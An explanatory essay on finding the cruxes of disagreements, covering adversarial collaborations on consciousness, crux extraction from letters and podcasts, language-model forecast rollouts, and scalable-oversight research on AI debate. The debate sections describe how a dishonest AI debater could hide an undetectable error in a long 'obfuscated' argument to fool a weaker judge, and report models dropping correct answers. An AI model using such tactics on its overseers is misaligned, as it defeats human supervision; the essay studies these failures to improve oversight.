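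IIT's supporters responded that the results supported their overall claim that the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness. They accepted that the synchrony prediction had failed, but thought this was probably because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted, and complained that the analysts had relaxed the registered rule for choosing electrodes. Ferrante and colleagues report that the stricter rule gave similar results.

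On the other side, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* counts the burst when a picture appears as a success for GNWT and argues that the study could not test the theory's most central predictions. Those predictions are about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, but every picture in the study was clearly visible.

The complaint about electrodes seems the better of the two. Doctors place electrodes where patients need them, so nobody could know beforehand how many would end up in the visual areas (though the two sides could have agreed on a minimum). But everyone knew from the start that the pictures would be visible, and GNWT's leading proponents had agreed to the design. Someone who thinks a test can't address a theory's central claims should say so before the results come in.

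Kahneman had predicted in his lecture that the theorists would go back on their promise to take unwelcome results seriously. He was largely right, although IIT's supporters admitted a failed prediction. In 2023 one of them, Christof Koch, also conceded defeat on a simpler question. He had bet the philosopher David Chalmers in 1998 that neuroscientists would work out within 25 years how consciousness arises.

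### Duhem's objection

The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained in 1906 why a losing side can nearly always find something else to blame. Every prediction depends on auxiliary assumptions as well as the theory, for instance about how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, you know only that at least one of these premises is false, not which one. The supporter of uniforms can say that pupils lied in the survey, or that the schools didn't enforce the rules.

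Sometimes that is the right response, and probability theory shows how far it is justified. Suppose she is 60% confident that uniforms reduce bullying and, independently, 90% confident that the survey works, and that a fall will appear only if she is right about both. The chance of no fall is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46. If no fall appears, her confidence that uniforms reduce bullying should drop to 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.46, or 13%, while her confidence in the survey should drop only to 78%. If she had started with only 50% confidence in the survey, the same result would leave her 43% confident that uniforms reduce bullying.

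So how much she can blame the survey depends on how much she trusted it beforehand, which is a good reason to write that down too. If she recorded 90% and now says the survey was never any good, everyone can see that she has changed her story.

Researchers can also check some of the assumptions separately. Faulty or badly placed electrodes can't easily explain why the prefrontal cortex showed no burst when a picture disappeared, because it responded strongly when the same picture appeared. Researchers can also turn an excuse into a new prediction. Kahneman's protocol allows each side another experiment for this purpose, and in the Linda study both men's explanations of an unwelcome result led to predictions that came true. The complaint about electrodes may get a similar test. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride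 and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, whose brains researchers can record in more detail.

This answers Duhem only in part, because nobody can list every assumption in advance. A theory's supporters may also commit only to predictions that could fail without threatening the theory. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that either side could change its account of where consciousness occurs in the brain and keep the mathematical or computational core of its theory. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* calls all three of the consortium's predictions "quite peripheral" for a similar reason. The predictions were cruxes for claims about the brain, but perhaps not for the theories themselves.

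Kahneman goes further. He says that people believe their reasons because they already believe the conclusion, so refuting the reasons changes little. His own example is the research on priming, such as a study in which people who had been made to think about old age walked more slowly. He devoted a book chapter to these findings and publicly retracted it when they failed to hold up, but he couldn't think of any important opinion he had changed as a result. If most beliefs are like this, few of the cruxes people name would change their conclusions if disproved.

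He still recommends the method, partly because other people are watching. He says that the priming researchers never conceded, but that everyone now knows a graduate student shouldn't stake a career on the subject. Anil Seth, a consciousness researcher who wasn't involved in the Cogitate study, similarly told Scientific American that its results probably won't change the minds of the theories' proponents but may sway the wider field.

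### Help from a language model

In a more recent case, the opponents did move closer together. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) took up a dispute about how people judge crowds. People shown a display of faces tend to overestimate the share that belong to a minority. The two camps disagreed about whether the overestimate is even larger when the group is also a minority in the viewer's own community.

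Language models extracted the competing claims, organised them to show where the camps disagreed, and drafted experiments. The researchers refined the drafts into two preregistered experiments that varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities. Participants overestimated the minority's share, and did so more when the group was also a minority in their own community. After the two camps saw the results, their levels of confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together.

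The language models may not have caused this. The study had no comparison group working without them, as the paper acknowledges, and its question was much narrower than whether a theory of consciousness is true. The experiments also directly varied what the camps disagreed about, which left fewer auxiliary assumptions to blame for the results. The paper suggests that a model can make collaboration easier to start and, by acting as an impartial observer, make it seem fairer to both sides.

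## Extracting cruxes from documents and recorded debates

The methods so far need people who will answer questions. Often you have only what they wrote or said, such as two reports that reach opposite conclusions, or a recorded debate. You can't ask the authors what would change their minds, but you can work out what their arguments depend on:

1. Write down each text's conclusion and ask whether one person could hold both. If so, the texts may not disagree.
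2. Break each text into numbered claims that each make a single point. Add any unstated assumptions the argument needs, and mark them as your additions.
3. Compare the two lists. Mark which claims match, which contradict each other, and which stand alone.
4. Keep the contradictions that lie upstream of the conclusion, meaning that they help to support it. Drop any that only restate the conclusion, and merge any that make the same point twice.
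5. Reverse each remaining claim, leave the rest of the argument as it was, and ask whether the conclusion still follows. Do this for both texts.

The middle three steps follow a prompt that Reber and colleagues wrote to have a language model compare two forecasts. The prompt also requires both answers to a crux to be objective claims about the world. That rule suits forecasts, but it excludes every dispute about values, so it is better dropped for political or moral arguments. The prompt has no reversal test, so it produces only candidate cruxes.

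### Two letters about free buses

Suppose a town is considering free buses, and the local newspaper prints two letters. The first is in favour:

> The council should make our buses free. Fares bring in £400,000 a year, and parking charges could replace that. The roads into the centre are jammed every morning. When Norbridge stopped charging, passenger numbers rose by half, and free buses would clear our roads too.

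The second is against:

> Free buses would be a mistake. Norbridge gained only a quarter more passengers. Nearly everyone who switches to a free bus used to walk, so the traffic would stay as it is. Fares bring in £400,000 a year, and with nowhere else to find the money, the council would cut the evening buses.

The comparison looks like this:

| | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fares bring in £400,000 a year | The same | Match |
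| 2 | The roads are jammed every morning | | Alone |
| 3 | Norbridge's passenger numbers rose by half | They rose by a quarter | Contradict |
| 4 | Many new passengers would otherwise drive (unstated) | Nearly all would otherwise walk | Contradict |
| 5 | Free buses would reduce traffic | They would not | Contradict |
| 6 | Parking charges could replace the fares | The council could not replace the money | Contradict |
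| 7 | | The council would cut the evening buses | Alone |
| 8 | Clearer roads are worth £400,000 a year (unstated) | | Alone |

The supporter never says that new passengers would leave their cars at home, but free buses couldn't clear the roads otherwise. The claim that fills a gap like this should be the weakest one that makes the argument work. She only needs many of the new passengers to be people who used to drive. If you wrote that all of them used to drive, her opponent could refute the claim without damaging her case.

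For each claim that stands alone, an analyst can ask whether the other author would deny it. The opponent doesn't mention traffic jams, but he says that traffic "would stay as it is", so he probably accepts that there is some. His view of claim 8 is less clear. If he thinks clearer roads aren't worth £400,000 a year, that may be his real crux, and no traffic survey will settle it. Reber and colleagues prompt the model to focus on contradictions, so it would probably miss this.

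Of the four contradictions, the one about Norbridge's passenger numbers fails the reversal test. A rise of a quarter would still take cars off the road if many of the new passengers used to drive, and a rise of half would take none off if they all used to walk. The contradiction about traffic passes, but resolving it depends on how the new passengers travel now, so it makes sense to settle that first.

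That leaves claims 4 and 6. The supporter's argument fails if nearly all the new passengers would otherwise walk. It also fails if the council can't replace the money, assuming she wouldn't give up the evening buses. Her opponent's argument fails only if he is wrong about both the passengers and the cost. If he is wrong only about the passengers, he can still object to the cost, and if he is wrong only about the cost, he can still say that the buses wouldn't reduce traffic.

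These cruxes come from the two letters, and the writers' actual cruxes may be different. For example, the opponent may have a financial interest that the letter doesn't mention, such as owning a car park.

### What an argument map adds

An argument map is a diagram with an arrow from each reason to the claim it supports. Unlike a list of claims, it shows whether the conclusion needs all of its premises together or any one of them would be enough, and it shows which claims depend on which. You can see, for example, that the contradiction about traffic follows from the one about passengers.

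Suppose both letter writers think that free buses are worthwhile if and only if two independent claims are both true: many new passengers would otherwise drive, and the council can replace the lost fare revenue. The supporter is 80% confident of each claim, so she should be 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% confident that free buses are worthwhile. Her opponent is 30% confident of each, which gives 9%.

If a survey shows that nearly all the new passengers would otherwise walk, both figures fall to zero and the argument is over. If it shows that many would otherwise drive, hers rises to 80% but his only to 30%, so he is still against. The claim about passengers is therefore a crux for her, but only the two claims together would change his mind. Many disputes over proposals work this way, because a plan usually needs several things to go right, so one failure is enough to justify an objection.

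People have drawn maps like this for decades. In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into six parts, including the data, the claim, and the "warrant" that connects them and that people often leave unstated. In 1976 the political scientist Robert Axelrod mapped the causal claims in policy documents. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, object that causal maps leave out definitions and value judgements, which can also decide a conclusion. They propose a notation with five types of premise:

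- factual: something is or was the case
- forecast: something will happen
- causal: one thing leads to another
- definitional: what a term covers
- moral: something is good or bad

They sort premises this way because different disagreements need different remedies. Research may settle a dispute about causes, while a dispute about values may need negotiation.

The notation joins premises with a plus sign both when the conclusion needs all of them and when any one is enough, so a reader looking for cruxes has to work out which is meant from the context. The argument in the bus example has two cruxes if the conclusion needs both premises, but none if either premise is enough.

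### Arguments about AI on a podcast

Truong and colleagues applied the notation to the Lex Fridman podcast, whose interviews usually last two or three hours and often feature AI researchers and technology executives. They collected 463 episodes from 2018 to April 2025, with 408 guests. GPT-4.1 divided the transcripts by topic. At each later stage, two language models worked separately and a third combined their answers. The models summarised what each guest said about AI, then listed the guest's conclusions, the premises for each, including unstated ones, and the links between them.

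This produced 1,130 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, which the models labelled optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. Twenty-six conclusions about whether AI might cause human extinction were optimistic and 43 pessimistic. Pairing every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one gives 1,118 pairs, and the models classified 1,072 of them as disagreements. In each of those, the models looked for the "root divergence", the earliest conflict that doesn't depend on another conflict.

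| Type of premise | Share of root divergences | Average share of premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 37% | 28% |
| Forecast | 27% | 15% |
| Factual | 19% | 38% |
| Definitional | 17% | 4% |
| Moral | 1% | 15% |

The second column shows how often each type would have been the root if the models had picked premises at random. Causal claims, forecasts and definitions were the root more often than chance, and facts and values less often. In a smaller comparison of 39 disagreeing pairs about jobs, 59% of the root divergences were causal and none were moral.

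Truong and colleagues conclude that people who disagree about extinction mostly disagree about whether engineers can design AI to behave safely or whether its behaviour emerges in ways nobody can foresee. In the debate about jobs, 70% of the causal divergences were about whether earlier technologies, which destroyed some jobs and created others, are a good guide to AI.

The finding about values is less secure than the table suggests. More than 90% of the moral premises were unstated, so the models supplied them to complete the arguments, and these tended to be premises that nobody disputes. For example, the models attributed to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy the premise that it would be bad if humanity were destroyed. Comparing premises like that is unlikely to reveal a moral conflict. The topic matters too, since people who agree that extinction would be terrible may still disagree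 about how much progress to give up to make it less likely.

A revised version from September 2026 compares many more pairs and adds a debate about AI and human relationships. It groups the arguments about jobs under several questions, one of which is whether freedom from work is a gain or a loss of identity and purpose. Truong and colleagues describe that disagreement as one of "different evaluations", which sounds like a dispute about values.

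The sample in the table is also smaller than it looks, because the 1,072 pairs come from only 69 arguments. A single optimist's unusual definition could cause up to 43 disagreements. The guests are not typical of the public either, and about 88% of them were men.

### A root divergence may not be a crux

Truong and colleagues illustrate their method with Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. LeCun concludes that a sudden, uncontrollable superintelligence wiping out humanity is implausible, while Yampolskiy concludes that superintelligent AI poses overwhelming risks that people can't adequately control. The root divergence the models chose is that LeCun thinks design can control AI's behaviour, whereas Yampolskiy thinks controlling superintelligence is impossible.

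That is a real conflict, but Yampolskiy's side of it nearly restates his conclusion, so Reber and colleagues' prompt would rule it out. A more useful candidate is a premise from earlier in his reasoning. In the same interview, Yampolskiy says that modern AI emerges from training processes that people poorly understand, which makes its abilities unpredictable. Researchers can at least partly test that by trying to predict what a new model will be able to do.

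LeCun might also keep his conclusion if he came to believe that design could not control AI's behaviour, because he would still have his arguments that progress will be gradual and that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. The method also doesn't test whether reversing a claim would change the conclusion, so the root divergences it finds are only candidate cruxes.

The labels can be imprecise. In this example, the models classified the divergence as factual, but nobody has built a superintelligence, so the claim that nobody could control one is at least partly a forecast.

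The early stages of the models' work were checked better than the later ones. Two people independently reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments, found no invented content, and accepted 196 without reservation. For finding the conflicts, the revised version reports how often the models agreed with each other. In 86% of cases on extinction, all three models gave the same answer about whether a pair disagreed. Both models that worked separately found the final version's conflict in 74% of cases, but they traced it to exactly the same premises in only 60%. So this method is probably more reliable for showing what a large debate is about than for finding the crux between two particular people.

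### Asking a language model for its own cruxes

A language model's forecast is also a document with an argument in it, and you can generate as many as you like. Reber and colleagues used this to compare three ways of finding the cruxes of a model's forecasts:

- Ask in advance. A model predicts which factual questions the forecasts will disagree on, before it sees any of them.
- Read one rollout. A model extracts the claims that a single forecast depends on.
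- Contrast many rollouts. A model compares every pair of forecasts and extracts the factual questions on which they take different sides.

They treated the third list as the standard and asked how well the other two matched it. They used two sets of questions:

| | Basketball | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 59 games in March Madness, a US college tournament | 15 events from a public forecasting site, such as whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy |
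| Rollouts for each question | 9 | 29 or 30 |
| Evidence in each rollout | One of three scouting reports on each team | Its own web searches |
| Evidence for the model asked in advance | All the scouting reports | Only the question |
| Forecasting model | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5 nano |
| Model asked in advance | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 |
| Model extracting cruxes from rollouts | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 mini |

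The models made all the forecasts in February and March 2026, before anyone knew the results.

### Comparing two lists of cruxes

Two lists can contain the same crux in different words, so Reber and colleagues took up to 25 cruxes from each list and used another language model to score how closely each pair matched. Under their main rule, two cruxes match if settling one would necessarily settle the other. For example, "Will world demand for oil have peaked in ten years?" matches "Will world demand for oil still be growing in ten years?" but doesn't match a question about sales of electric cars. An algorithm then grouped the matching cruxes into clusters. They measured the overlap between the lists as the share of clusters that contain cruxes from both.

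A raw overlap is hard to interpret because it depends on the sizes of the clusters. A crux alone in its cluster can't be shared, while a large cluster will almost always contain something from each list. Reber and colleagues therefore calculated a shuffled baseline. They kept the clusters as they were, reassigned the cruxes to the two lists at random, and measured the overlap again. With a cruxes in one list and b in the other, the chance that a cluster of size c contains some of both is:

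P(shared) = 1 − [C(a, c) + C(b, c)] / C(a + b, c)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 25 cruxes in each list, the chance is zero for a single crux, 51% for a cluster of two and 95% for a cluster of five. The baseline is the average of this chance over all clusters. It is higher for Metaculus, where cruxes formed about five clusters per event, than for basketball, where they formed about 20 per game.

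| | Overlap with the many-rollout list | Shuffled baseline | Questions below their own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball, asked in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% | 55 of 59 |
| Basketball, one rollout | 18.8% | 25.1% | 47 of 59 |
| Metaculus, asked in advance | 39.9% | 70.9% | 13 of 15 |
| Metaculus, one rollout | 48.5% | 44.0% | 2 of 15 |

For the one-rollout rows, Reber and colleagues first removed any crux that came from a comparison involving that rollout, so that the rollout couldn't match itself.

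The cruxes that models named in advance fell far short of the baseline on both sets of questions. The shuffle mixes the two lists, so the baseline is roughly the overlap you would expect if both were samples from the same source. Falling below it shows that models, when asked in advance, tend to raise different questions from the ones their forecasts later disagree on. It doesn't show that the cruxes they named were worse than random guesses.

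A single rollout did much better relative to its baseline. In basketball, its roughly 12 cruxes matched 29% of the many-rollout list, while the 25 cruxes named in advance matched 26%. One rollout still misses most of the points on which the other rollouts differ, at least in basketball. On Metaculus, its cruxes matched about as well as a random sample from the many-rollout list, but 15 events are too few to show small differences.

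The improvement seems to come mainly from having many rollouts, rather than from comparing them in pairs. When Reber and colleagues extracted cruxes from each rollout separately and pooled them, the overlap in basketball was 28.2%, against a baseline of 30.8%, and the overlap on Metaculus was 60.5%, against 65.0%. Pairwise comparison has the advantage of recording which side each forecast took.

In basketball, the number of distinct cruxes rose from about 4 with two rollouts to 28 with nine, with no sign of levelling off. Five of the nine rollouts produced 61% of the 28, and seven produced 83%. On Metaculus, the number seemed to level off at about five.

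### Is the gap only a matter of wording?

The cruxes named in advance were vaguer. In basketball, 32% of them included a specific value, such as a team's turnover rate, compared with 91% of those from many rollouts. When Reber and colleagues asked for specific cruxes, the overlap stayed at about 17%. The gap from the baseline shrank from 24.7 to 16.4 points only because the baseline fell. Neither looser nor stricter matching rules closed the gap.

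The gap also appeared in three other models, all open-weight. Models were only about one percentage point better at predicting the cruxes of their own forecasts than those of another model's. So they seem to be poor at predicting what any model's forecasts will disagree about, not just their own.

A simpler explanation for part of the gap on Metaculus is that the model asked in advance saw no search results. Some of the Frontier forecasts depended on two things the forecasting model had found on the web, a bankruptcy-risk score and the troubles of a rival, Spirit Airlines. In basketball, the model asked in advance saw all the scouting reports, so it can't have lacked the evidence.

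### Disagreements that may not matter

The more serious doubt is about the many-rollout list itself. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one of its cruxes was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game against Arizona State. Anyone can look that up, and it is hard to believe the answer would change who wins. Each rollout read only one report on each team, so two forecasts could differ on such a point just because one report mentioned it. A crux named in advance for the same game, whether free throws would be decisive, is vague but might matter more.

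The comparison prompts have no reversal test to remove questions like this, and Reber and colleagues count every crux equally. They acknowledge that the gap would matter less if the missing cruxes would barely move the forecasts, but they leave weighting by value of information to future work. Without that weighting, the study shows that models can't predict where their forecasts will differ, which is weaker than showing they can't predict what matters.

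The forecasts were also sometimes poor. In one rollout about Frontier, dated 1 March, the model lowered its estimate because the airline had not filed for bankruptcy by 1 May, which was still two months away. It also counted the absence of a filing as evidence twice. Contrasting rollouts may expose such a mistake if other rollouts don't make it, but the resulting crux would be about an error rather than a real uncertainty.

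The paper has several other limits:

- Most of the models were small. On CruxBench, more capable models wrote better cruxes, so stronger ones may do better here too. GPT-5.4, the most capable model that Reber and colleagues asked in advance, had no search results to work with.
- The size of the Metaculus gap is unstable. When the model named its cruxes a second time, the gap changed by about ten points.
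- One model decided all the matches. Reber and colleagues chose its instructions by how well they agreed with another language model's judgements, not with people's. Only three of the matching pairs in that check came from different lists, which is too few to show how accurate the matching is where it counts.
- Nobody tested whether the cruxes help a person make a better forecast or decision. The method has also been tried only on yes-or-no forecasts, not on reports or plans.

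### Getting cruxes from a model in practice

Asking a model for cruxes in advance is still a reasonable way to find questions to investigate. The study doesn't show that those questions are bad, but they may not be what the model's recommendation will depend on.

For an important decision, it helps to generate several answers, extract the claims each one depends on, and keep the claims on which the answers differ. This is cheap with small models. Reber and colleagues estimate that the 36 comparisons for one basketball game cost six to eight cents, not counting the forecasts themselves. The claims on which every answer agrees are also worth checking, because comparing the answers won't reveal a mistake that all the answers share.

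The next step is the reversal test, which is easier to do with a model than with the author of a letter. You ask the model to forecast again assuming one answer to the crux, then assuming the other. If the forecast hardly changes, you can drop the question, however much the original answers disagreed about it.

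## Using cruxes to judge arguments between AI systems

A crux helps you judge a dispute only if you can check whether the crux is true. That is hard when the dispute is between AI models that know far more about the subject than you do. Suppose one model has written 10,000 lines of software and says that it works, and another says that it doesn't. You can't read all the code, and you may not understand the parts you do read. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of how people, or weaker models that they trust, can supervise models more capable than themselves.

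### Debate as a search for one checkable claim

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two models to argue for their answers in front of a human judge, with each model rewarded for winning. The debaters narrow the dispute until they reach a claim that the judge can check, so the judge doesn't have to solve the problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for software. One model writes a function, and a reviewing model says that it returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding model goes through the function line by line to show that the value is right. The reviewer objects to one line, which relies on a library of ready-made code. The coding model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version.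 The judge can check which version the company runs without reading anything else.

Counting prime numbers shows how quickly this can narrow a dispute. In Irving and colleagues' example, Alice states how many primes there are in a range too large for the judge to check. She must also give a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on. Suppose she claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six:

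| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge now only has to notice that 15 is 3 × 5. A range of a million numbers would take about 20 steps instead of four.

Whether 15 is prime is a crux for the judge, but it may not be one for the debaters. People in a double crux conversation say what would change their own minds, whereas a model that changes its answer in a debate loses.

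The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge who can only do quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems that could take exponentially long to work through alone. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge needs to read very little. If one debater writes out a computation of a million simple steps, the other needs 20 bits to point to a faulty one. The judge reads those 20 bits and three more, for the step's result and its two inputs.

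Some questions are harder to narrow down. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study debates in which the models can only reveal individual facts. An honest debater can reveal every fact the answer depends on if there are at least as many rounds as facts. Otherwise, the debate may fail. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of 100 switches are on. A judge who has seen 99 of them may still have no idea of the answer. Halving the set of switches would solve this, because Alice would have to commit to a count for each half.

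People may judge badly even when the final claim is simple. OpenAI's 2018 blog post *AI safety via debate* warns that they may believe whatever they want to.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting game, Bob always knows which half is wrong, but in other debates the honest debater may not be able to find the error. For *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They changed the rules to stop several dishonest tactics, but found no way to stop a dishonest debater from making a long argument with an error that nobody could find.

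They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that such a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime, because it has no factor below some number X and none between X and its square root. Bob knows that one of these statements is false. But to say which, he would have to start finding the factors, and no publicly known method can do that in a reasonable time.

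The false statement is a crux in the strict sense, since Alice's argument fails without it, but neither debater can identify it. If Bob offers the quick test as his own proof, Alice can likewise say it must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably tell these two arguments apart because they look so different. For the physics questions, they couldn't find a reliable way to tell such arguments apart.

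In their recipe for a dishonest argument, Alice picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. She argues that it supports her answer, then defends the sub-claim the same way, and repeats this many times. Some of the sub-claims will probably be false, but she doesn't know which, so Bob can't learn which ones from anything she says.

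Checking steps at random doesn't help a judge much. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks 20 of them has a 2% chance of finding it. An honest argument of the same length would look much the same to the judge. To be 90% confident that all 1,000 steps are right, the judge would need to be about 99.99% confident of each one, assuming the errors are independent. In Barnes and Christiano's honest examples, judges often needed to be at least 99% confident of a single step, which was probably unreasonable.

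An honest debater can't always avoid this by giving a shorter argument. An expert's reasons may depend on concepts and experience that the judge lacks, and explaining them in full takes many more steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly argues that an AI model's own reasoning may be short when the version a person could check is too long for the model to write out.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a long argument is trustworthy only if a random search would probably find a flaw if the conclusion were wrong. For that, the argument must be either short enough to search or robust enough that its conclusion can't be wrong unless many of its steps are.

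### Betting on where the error is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate for robust arguments. It no longer requires Bob to find the false step:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for them.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that sub-claim until they reach something the judge can check.

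Alice earns more the further off Bob's estimate is, but only if she is right about the direction of his error. Before the last round, the rules also penalize Bob if his estimates are inconsistent with those from the previous round.

Suppose Alice splits the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob gives each range a 10% chance of containing the smaller factor. Alice doesn't know where it is, so she will probably choose a range without it, and Bob's estimate for that range will be only 10 percentage points off. If she splits that range into ten, he will be off by about one point. She earns very little, so hiding an error no longer helps her.

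But Bob could use the same tactic against a true argument with ten essential steps. He could say that one step is false, give each a 10% chance of being the false one, and again be only slightly wrong about each. The protocol therefore works for honest provers only if their arguments are stable. An argument has stability ρ (lower is better) if assigning each sub-claim at most an ε chance of being wrong means the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong.

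Suppose a conclusion is true if most of 99 studies support it. If 66 studies support it, 17 of those, or about a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 support it, one error is enough, so ρ is 50.

In the 50-study case, every supporting study is a strict crux. In the 66-study case, no single study is a strict crux, but any 17 together are, like the co-cruxes in CFAR's essay. Cruxes are a problem when there are many claims, any of which could overturn the conclusion alone. A conclusion that depends on a single sub-claim doesn't have this problem, because its ρ is 1 and everyone knows which claim to check.

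Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about a debate with d rounds after the opening one:

- An honest prover who knows the answer to every sub-claim and has a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. With three rounds, that is 1/256 if ρ is 4, but less than one in six million if ρ is 50.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that can limit the prover's average reward to that amount times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small margin. This holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable.

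Training that rewards winning should therefore favour correct answers. But the guarantee is an average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about any particular one. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the proven limit on how much grows at least eightfold with each extra sub-claim in a round. (An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which three of the co-authors found and corrected by redefining stability.)

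The protocol also rejects a true claim if the prover knows only unstable arguments for it. Mathematical proofs are an example, since one false step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software check the mathematical claims and using debate for the rest.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probabilities with a simpler choice. Alice says which sub-claims are true. Bob either picks one to examine or shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses. If Alice claims that 66 of 99 studies support her when fewer than half do, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false. One random check would catch her about a quarter of the time, and ten would catch her about 95% of the time. If she claims only 50, there may be just one false claim, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so he objects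 that her argument is too sensitive.

This version gives a guarantee for each question, and Bob has a single honest strategy that works whatever strategy Alice uses. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses the judge only as a source of verdicts. Both protocols are supported by mathematical proofs, but it is not yet known how well they work with language models and ordinary questions.

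### Letting the models change sides

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, take a different approach, based partly on double crux. Their protocol, disagreement resolution, lets the models change their answers:

1. Two models answer a multiple-choice question independently and explain their reasoning. The process continues only if they disagree.
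2. Each model reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists every conflict between them, and says who has the stronger argument on each.
3. Each model keeps its own answer or adopts the other's, explains why, and reports low, medium or high confidence.
4. They repeat the exchange until they agree or have had five turns.
5. A weaker model, the judge, gives the final answer. It may overrule them.

A debate between two models can end in three ways. In a truth consensus, both models end with the right answer. In an agreement trap, both end with a wrong one. In a disagreement collapse, they still disagree after the last turn. A debate with fixed positions always ends in disagreement.

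Jiang and colleagues define a crux as a disputed premise, inference step or sub-question. But the prompt is to find all the conflicts, with no instruction to identify which ones the answer depends on. Without a reversal test, these conflicts are only candidate cruxes.

In one example, the models had to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each once, and choose the correct intermediate result. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, which is right because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6 and offered 3 × 7 + 3 = 24, which leaves out a 7. In the first turn each model adopted the other's answer, and in the second both switched back. In the third, only GPT-4o switched, so they agreed on 3/7.

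The crux was whether a solution had to use all four numbers. Claude listed that as a conflict only in the third turn, when GPT-4o was already switching, so naming the crux can't explain the switch. In the fourth round of a debate on the same question, Claude pointed out that GPT-4o had used only three numbers. The judge relied on this to choose the right answer, which is how Irving and colleagues meant debate to work.

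### The results

Jiang and colleagues used three sets of difficult questions: GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) and text-only multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). They kept 620 cases in which the two models disagreed and one of them was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. For comparison, the judges also answered alone, after a five-round debate, and after reading advice from each model with no exchange between the models.

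| Percentage correct | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Separate advice | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Always trusting the stronger model | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average. It did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, models and questions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of those.

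Debate was a weak method to compare against, though, since exactly one model was right and tossing a coin between their answers would have scored 50%. Debate may have done poorly partly because both models were defending answers they had chosen themselves. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) report that models argue more persuasively for positions they believe. A model may therefore be at a disadvantage in a debate when it lies, but not when it is sincerely mistaken.

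Debate also scored 7.8 points below separate advice, which accounts for more than half of the 12.9-point gap. The other 5.1 points are disagreement resolution's gain over separate advice, which came entirely from the GLM and Kimi pair. For GPT-4o and Claude, separate advice did better than disagreement resolution.

Always trusting the stronger model would have worked slightly better, but you would need to know in advance which model that was. Jiang and colleagues removed the stronger model's advantage in a second test by dropping questions at random until each model was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution then scored between 60% and 77% on GPQA and SuperGPQA, so the exchange helped the models find the right answer. On HLE it scored between 34% and 52%, no better than chance.

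### Finding cruxes or just agreeing?

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the models reached agreement in 607 cases and still disagreed in 12. The judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of the 607. Its prompt contained the models' final reasoning but not the conflicts they had listed. The judge almost never had a dispute to settle, so if the cruxes helped, they must have helped the models.

Nearly all the errors were therefore agreement traps. The worst case was GPT-4o and Claude on HLE. Claude was right at the start in 64% of these cases, but the judges were right in only about 38% after the discussion, so Claude must often have given up a correct answer.

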